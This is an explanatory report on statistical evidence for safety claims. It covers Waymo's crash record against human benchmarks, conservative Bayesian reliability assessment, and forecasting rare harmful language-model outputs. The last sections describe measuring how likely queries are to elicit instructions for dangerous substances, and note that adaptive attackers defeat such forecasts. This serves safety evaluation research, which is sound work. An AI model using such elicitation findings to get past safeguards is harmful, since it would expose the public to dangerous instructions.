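A fleet that is much safer than human drivers needs fewer miles than the third row suggests, but the formula behind that row is unreliable for large improvements because it uses an approximation that requires about 30 events. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million required even with no deaths. An exact test that allows up to two deaths requires about 580 million miles, and this fleet would have an 87% chance of passing it.

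Kalra and Paddock also warn that the rate for human drivers is uncertain. Drivers don't report every crash, one year's figures are only an estimate, and the rate changes as cars improve. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes it had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, as a number and a percentage. The counts below come from those two figures. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

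| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |

These figures include every crash of the stated kind, whoever was at fault. The largest difference is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and it had only 48% fewer of these than human drivers would have had. In most of them the other driver seems to have hit the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo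 from behind.

With 183 events, the injury rate has a margin of error of about 15%, smaller than the 20% in RAND's second row. The serious-crash rate is much less precise because it is based on only three events, but its 95% upper bound of one crash per 35 million miles is still far below the human rate of about one per 4.7 million.

Figures for single cities need more care. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the reported difference in each city is "100% fewer" than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so Waymo's zero there is strong evidence that it is safer. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

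The count of three could still rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report rates the injury as incapacitating or fatal, and lists the crash as "unknown" until it has the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale. The SUV's driver was taken to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's figures to December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 all imply three serious crashes, so this one is probably either waiting for a police report or was rated less severe by the police. Adding it would change the reduction from 95% to 93%.

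### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of automated cars. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They kept the 159 crashes (22%) for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

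Waymo had driven 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%), but this is based on only 14 crashes. In seven other crashes, it was unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt. If all the unclear cases for both Waymo and human drivers involved injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75%.

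The judgement about which crashes to keep affects the result more than sampling error does. The reports included 372 crashes of Waymos without a driver. Counting them all would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate. The researchers kept 17% of those crashes, and would have had to keep 55% for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the written accounts, and it kept 26.8% of crashes, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's share rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would be about 61% below the human rate.

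Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers'. This is almost no evidence either way, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9. The 95% interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures imply about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68.

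The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may explain the gap. This is plausible because Waymo says California's police data systematically leave out many crashes with only property damage, and missing human crashes would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

### Disputes over the comparison

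Waymo divides the police count of human injury crashes by 0.68 to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report. That estimate is national, and reporting varies from place to place. Without the correction, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer. With an older estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite, 25% unreported, it would have 80% fewer. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and it has 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments and 95% fewer with serious injuries.

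The IIHS researchers accounted for unreported human crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding crashes to the human count. They found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as the 82% in Waymo's analysis. The agreement suggests that neither method is badly wrong, although both analyses use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

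The choice of roads matters more. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco included Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. The table compares the two benchmarks, with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes removed.

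| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | The same, IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two figures nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's adjustment makes sense, because city streets differ from suburban ones and its cars drive mainly in the city. Still, more than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts come from San Francisco, so the headline figures depend heavily on the adjustment for that city.

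A deliberately harsh check uses the IIHS human rates for all four cities, does not correct for unreported crashes, and counts every injury crash in Waymo's own figures, even those that nobody would have reported to police. Waymo then has about 176 injury crashes, 54% fewer than the 379 that human drivers would have had. This is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's injury crashes with only the human ones that police know about. Since Waymo's advantage remains even here, no reasonable choice of benchmark removes it.

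Adjusting for location does not remove every difference in driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The cars also rarely drive in snow in their current cities, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of human crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. That could mean Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Nobody has the mileage figures needed to correct for either difference.

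Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the average represents the driving its cars replace, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol, distraction and fatigue played a part in at most 53.5% of fatal crashes. As a rough estimate, if removing those drivers cut serious crashes by the same share, the expected number would fall from 58 to 27, and Waymo's count of three would still be 89% lower.

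Newer cars also crash less. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, allowed for this when comparing insurance claims, and covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

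Empty driverless cars also lower the injury rate regardless of how well they drive, because they have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, and that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo makes the good counterargument that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

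### Who holds the data

Waymo counts its own miles and writes its own crash reports, and a company's account can be incomplete. Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, settled with NHTSA in 2024 after failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. According to Understanding AI, Tesla removes the written account of each crash from the public version of its reports, so outsiders can't judge what happened.

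A written account of a crash can mislead readers even when it includes all the facts. In 26 crashes, coded data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Based on the companies' written accounts, Jang's language model classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of those crashes. Jang therefore used the coded data to determine which vehicle struck the other. Some accounts also omitted facts, including 20 that did not mention an airbag deployment, out of 112 crashes in which one occurred.

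Waymo's three serious crashes give an upper bound of 7.75 over the whole distance, and human drivers would have had 58. The formula for missed events raises Waymo's bound to 58 only if s is about 0.13, which would mean that Waymo was leaving out almost seven of every eight serious crashes. It is hard to believe that so many crashes that send people to hospital would go unreported, and NHTSA can investigate a company that it suspects of under-reporting. Insurance claims are a further check, because injured people have their own reasons to file them.

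Waymo also makes its work easier to check by publishing the federal report number for each crash, its miles in each area and the human data behind its benchmark. Its release notes also list errors, such as a data file from October 2024 that marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the rates on its website were correct. Companies that do not publish mileage leave a larger gap in the record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring, and the study behind it recommends compulsory mileage reports by month and location.

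### What the record supports

The record now supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in the areas they serve. The benchmark is not precise enough to support a figure as exact as 82%, but the reduction is still more than half under the harsh check above. The claim about serious crashes is also well supported. Even if the San Francisco benchmark for them were 3.6 times too high, human drivers would still have had about 35 serious crashes, and the 95% interval for the reduction would be 75% to 98%.

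Neither claim covers other companies, freeways or snow. Both describe an average over many software versions since 2020, not the current version. Waymo says that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions, and it relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

### Deaths

The record of driverless cars does not yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately.

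The IIHS researchers found no fatal Waymo crash up to December 2024. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

At least two people have since died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, according to the incident tracker humanoidliability.pages.dev, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, Understanding AI reports, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it left the road to enter a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and he or she died in hospital. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash. Both crashes still belong in the comparison because the human figures also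 include drivers who were hit by someone else. Excluding them would mean judging fault in thousands of human crashes too.

RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which is close to Waymo's total of 271 million, assumes no deaths and counts people killed per mile. The IIHS data are a better match because they count vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Human drivers had 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six by June 2026. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more.

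With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to meet the standard, a total it probably passed in July 2026. With three, it would need about 350 million. In November 2026 a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that one person had life-threatening injuries. The benchmark is also rough, since people may die less often on the slow streets where many of Waymo's crashes happen. One more fatal crash or a slightly lower benchmark would reverse the result, so it is a poor basis for certification.

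The fall in serious crashes is much clearer than any fall in deaths, but Waymo's three serious crashes give no support for assuming that deaths have fallen by 95% too. That would follow if the fatal share of serious crashes were the same for Waymo as for human drivers, for whom the two benchmarks imply that about one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. Under Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. If the true share were one in ten, the chance of at least two fatal crashes in three would be only about 3%. Three crashes are still too few to establish that Waymo's share is different.

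## How other evidence reduces the data needed

An assessor deciding before release has far less outcome data than Waymo has now, but usually has other grounds for confidence, such as how engineers built the system, what they checked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can take this prior knowledge into account, but it is difficult to state the initial confidence without claiming more than the evidence supports.

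### The trouble with a complete prior

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. An assessor may be able to defend one of those probabilities, such as 90% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, but hardly anyone could defend the rest. Zhao and colleagues note that people usually pick a standard distribution because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, and so add beliefs that nobody has justified.

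These extra beliefs do little harm when there are many failures to learn from, but with few or none they can decide the result. Suppose two assessors want to know whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and both give a 90% probability that it fails once in 10,000. The first assigns the other 10% to a failure rate of once in 100, and the second assigns it to a rate just over once in 1,000.

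The system then completes 1,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 100 trials would almost never do that, so the first assessor's doubt falls from 10% to about one in 190,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 would do so 37% of the time, so the second assessor's doubt falls only to 4.3%. Both assessors started with the same evidence and saw the same data, so their conclusions differ only because of the part of the prior for which neither had any evidence.

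### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior consistent with the one probability the assessor can defend, updating each on the data, and reporting the lowest resulting confidence.

Zhao and colleagues prove which prior gives the lowest confidence. Their assessor starts with two beliefs about the unknown failure rate X:

- There is a probability θ that X is no higher than ε, the level the engineers were aiming for.
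- X is certainly no lower than some tiny floor, because even perfect software runs on hardware that can break.

The assessor wants to claim that X is no higher than p, a looser bound than ε. By the theorem, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on two points, one at or below ε with probability θ and the other at or above p with probability 1 − θ.

If the system has completed n trials without a failure, the two points are ε and p themselves. Among systems that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record counts least in its favour. Among systems that are too dangerous, one only just worse than p is the most likely to get through the test. The prior puts nothing between ε and p, because systems there would make the claim true. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

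θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For 95% confidence, the odds in favour of the claim must reach 19 to 1. Solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

When p is much larger than ε, the denominator is close to p. The table compares the results for that case with the classical requirement.

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean trials for 95% confidence | The same, if p is 1 in 1,000 | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
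|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/p | about 5,140 | 6.8/p |
| 50% | 2.9/p | about 2,940 | 4.6/p |
| 90% | 0.75/p | about 750 | 2.4/p |
| Classical test, no prior | 3.0/p | 2,995 | 4.6/p |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing needed by three-quarters, and weak prior confidence increases it. When the target is 95% confidence, a prior of about 49% neither reduces nor increases the testing needed, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no trials.

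The saving also depends on claiming a much weaker bound than the engineers were aiming for. With a prior of 90%, the method needs more trials than the rule of three when p is less than about a third above ε. No failure-free record, however long, can support a bound below ε, because the assessor said only that the rate was probably no higher than ε, and in the least favourable case it is exactly ε.

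### What this means for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to deaths per mile. They consider the claim that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The engineers' goal is a rate 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets this goal, conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million.

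Driving 69 million miles without a death is weak evidence of safety on its own. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing so, which makes the classical confidence only 53%. The Bayesian assessor starts 90% confident that the fleet is safe, or at odds of 9 to 1, and the miles roughly double those odds to 19 to 1, or 95%. In Kaur's terms, the miles contribute about one bit of evidence. If only half of such fleets met the goal, the same record would justify 68% confidence, so the 95% figure is only as trustworthy as the initial 90%.

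The first death removes this advantage. By the same formula, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would then need about 1.56 billion miles to claim that the fleet is as safe as human drivers, compared with about 435 million under the classical bound. After a death, the least favourable prior places the good fleets at the floor instead of at ε. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A fleet that safe would practically never kill anyone, so under this prior a death makes it almost certain that the fleet is a bad one. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles, so hundreds of millions of miles can depend on an estimate of how often a tyre bursts fatally.

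Zhao and colleagues also give the miles needed to support stricter claims, starting from 90% prior confidence. A fleet with one death needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. A fleet with 43 deaths needs 79 billion miles to support a bound 20% below the human rate, compared with 6.4 billion under that same prior.

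They defend the larger figures as serving public safety, but the last one is hard to justify. A fleet with 43 deaths in 79 billion miles has an observed death rate about one-sixteenth of the bound. The two-point prior allows only fleets that almost never kill anyone and fleets worse than the bound, and neither kind would plausibly produce that record. An ordinary upper bound on the death rate, calculated from the 43 deaths, makes better use of the evidence.

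Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that these two-point priors do not describe what the assessor believes. The constraints express the assessor's beliefs, and the prior is the most pessimistic one that satisfies them. As the assessor justifies more constraints, the result approaches what an ordinary complete prior would give. An assessor who finds the result absurdly pessimistic can therefore look for evidence that supports another constraint.

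A prior that is conservative for one question can be too optimistic for another. If the assessor wants the average death rate after n clean miles, instead of the confidence in a bound, the least favourable prior puts the bad fleets at a rate of about 1/n, because such a fleet is still dangerous but could plausibly have driven n miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues show that using this prior to calculate confidence in a bound gives results that are too optimistic. After 100 million clean miles, for example, it puts the bad fleets at about 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the human rate. Every fleet it allows is then safer than human drivers, so the calculated confidence is 100% instead of the correct 96%.

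### Where prior confidence can come from

The natural source is the track record of earlier systems that the same people built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for this. Suppose a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, each use is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance was equally plausible at first. The probability that the next use succeeds is then

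(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Eight successes out of eight give 90%. Reaching 95% takes 18 out of 18, and reaching 99% takes 98 out of 98. Few organisations have built that many similar safety-critical systems.

Knowing that a past system succeeded is harder still, because success here means meeting the goal ε. In the driverless-car example, showing this with 95% classical confidence would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Eight such fleets would need 220 billion miles in total, and their record would reduce the testing needed for the ninth by only about 200 million miles. The argument can work for products already in use on a huge scale, since normal use provides the records without extra testing, but a new technology has no such products.

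Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, face the same difficulty when they try to learn how often a development process produces fault-free software. Nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults, because the most anyone can observe is that it has not failed yet.

Littlewood and Strigini think even their modest rule is probably optimistic, because the next system may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. They ask whether building software that lands an aircraft is similar to building software that controls it throughout the flight, and note that there is no convincing measure of similarity. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), Ariane 4 had 113 successful launches and three failures by the time it retired, but that record could not have justified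 reusing its software on Ariane 5. Compliance with a software standard is another common reason for confidence, and in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Littlewood and Strigini propose experiments to test how much confidence it deserves.

A simple safety subsystem is a more promising source. A driverless car might have a separate monitor whose only job is to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check a small conventional program far more thoroughly than the network that drives the car, and may even have grounds to believe that it contains no faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts find it easier to judge whether a program is simple enough to be free of faults than whether a complex, imperfect one has a tiny failure rate. Any initial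 belief in perfection, however small, also removes the barrier at ε, because a long enough record without failures can then support any bound above zero.

A possibly perfect backup also avoids the main problem with redundant software, which is that different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault. The 2018 paper describes an earlier result that the two then fail together on at most

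1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 demands.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a backup with any fault fails whenever the main system does, so it does not require the two programs to fail independently. It does assume that knowing the backup has a fault would not help the assessor predict when the main system will fail. Uncertainty about the two inputs adds up, so an assessor who is 95% confident in each can be only 90% confident in their product.

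The safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, combined complex software with a simpler hardware backup. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the hardware. The regulators accepted that figure on evidence such as the quality of the development process. Representative testing after the reactor was licensed supported their judgement at high confidence, but nobody had recorded how confident they were beforehand or needed to be.

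Mathematical proof is the third possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini identify two limits. First, if a proof contains a mistake, the assessor knows nothing about the true failure rate. They expected better techniques to make such mistakes much rarer. The second limit is more fundamental, because a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. For example, a proof that a car always brakes for objects its sensors report doesn't show that it will brake for an object the sensors miss.

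### Why learned systems get less credit

All three sources are weaker for systems that learn from examples. Zhao and colleagues note that, despite intense research, engineers cannot yet prove that a learned driving system is designed correctly. A proof requires a precise statement of correct behaviour, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. Track records are also short, because developers often change their methods and retrain their systems.

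This leaves the simple monitor, but its reliability depends on what the learned system does. A monitor that catches 99% of one network's dangerous manoeuvres may catch fewer of another's, because the second network makes different mistakes. Monitors work best when danger is easy to define, as with an obstacle in the car's path. A monitor that judges whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful has to interpret language, so it will probably be a learned system itself.

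Zhao and colleagues argue against treating a decline in disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from a driverless car, as evidence of safety. Disengagements are far more common than crashes and became rarer as the technology improved. However, cautious drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones miss real dangers that happen to end harmlessly. As a car improves, its driver is likely to trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall faster than dangerous mistakes do. Rewarding a low count would also encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of danger. The trend might still support a prior if companies excluded unnecessary takeovers, identified the dangers drivers missed and showed that their past forecasts had been accurate at the high confidence levels required.

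### When the safety argument is wrong

Any prior confidence that comes from an argument is limited by the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this to reports that put the probability of a catastrophe extremely low. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the probability that matters is

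P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total risk is 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Revising the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total risk.

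A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Retraction is only a rough guide, because many flawed papers are never retracted and physics may have fewer errors than medicine. Longer arguments also have more steps that could contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, took about 30 steps to show that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

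That analysis was indeed flawed, because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety without accounting for how nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The case supports the worry that experts overlook flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The risk depends as much on the probability of a flaw as on the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate.

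A flaw in a report of a moderate risk could just as easily mean that the report overstated the risk. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take such reports at face value, the weighted average of the two answers would be about one in ten million, still 100 times the reported figure.

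The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Any the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped harmlessly inside the Earth. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No set of human arguments is reliable enough to justify such a figure, even if the conclusion is correct.

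For ordinary systems, a fairly small amount of testing can limit how much a possible flaw in the safety argument raises the estimated chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst assumption about the other 1% is that the system always fails, so the overall chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case drops to 0.057%, because a system that almost always fails could not have produced that result.

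If the doubt about the argument is x, the most it can add to the average chance of failure after n clean trials is about x/(2.7n). With a doubt of one in 1,000 and 10,000 clean trials, that is about one in 27 million, while 10,000 clean trials without an argument give a 95% bound of one in 3,300. The first figure is an average chance of failure and the second is an upper bound, but they show how much combining an argument with testing can help. Nobody can run 10,000 trials of an event that would destroy the Earth, so Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

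## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no failures gives the same upper bound whether the true failure rate is just below that bound or a million times lower. To learn more from the same number of trials, testers need information other than whether each trial failed. They can measure how close the system came to failing, study a version that fails more often, or prove that most inputs cannot make it fail.

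The first two approaches only estimate the failure rate, and the true rate may be far higher. Proof combined with sampling gives an upper bound at a stated confidence level, which a statistical safety claim needs.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. This probability may differ greatly between two queries that the model refused. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a test to forecast the highest one among the queries the model will receive after release.

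They first estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. They then take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least as high as each one. In a test of 1,000 queries, that share is one in 1,000 for the top score and one in 100 for the tenth. They plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line:

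ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

If the model will receive n queries after release, the method extends the line to the point where the share is 1/n and converts the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the tenth worst has 10⁻⁴. On a line through those two points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces the size of the exponent by 25%. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about one in 180. The probability would be about one in 50 for the worst of 100,000 queries and about one in 18 for the worst of a million.

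The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the plot becomes straight at high enough scores. In a small test, even the ten highest scores may be too low for the plot to be straight.

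Anthropic's research summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because many lakes in summer turn abruptly colder below a warm upper layer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it from the model without generating any answers.

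Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

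In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for a large error on that scale.

The worst query is only part of the risk. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

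1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 500,000 queries is over 99%. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts come without margins of error, so a developer cannot turn one into an upper bound. They also apply only when queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, and attackers who adapt would break that condition. Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and they extrapolated by a factor of at most 900 when forecasting the worst query.

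### Too high in the usual case, too low in the dangerous one

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, traced the sources of error in these forecasts and found that the method usually predicts too much risk. Even when the true plot is perfectly straight, the ten highest test scores scatter around it by chance, and a line fitted to them overshoots on average. If the release is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast matches the risk expected from a release 4.6 times as large as the actual one. If the release is 1,000 times as large as the test, that factor is nearly ten. Simulations with a million trials at each size gave almost exactly the predicted bias.

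The overshoot makes the forecasts more cautious, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. A curved plot can add to the overshoot or cancel part of it. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several measures of risk in a million real chatbot conversations and found that the plot's shape varied widely between measures and between test sizes.

A far more serious error occurs when the test misses a rare and severe kind of failure. Suppose a share ε of queries belongs to that kind, the test has m queries and the release has N. The chance that the kind is absent from the test but present after release is

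(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

If one query in 10,000 is of a rare kind, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will include none of that kind and a release of 100,000 will include some. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast will be too low even if those scores lie on a straight line. To have a 95% chance of including at least one rare query, the test would need about 30,000 queries, the same number that direct sampling needs to catch a one-in-10,000 failure.

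### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. They repeatedly split a pool of queries at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, make a forecast from the test set, and measure its error on the deployment set. They adjust the model to reduce the squared error. Early versions of the method often made the model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a query.

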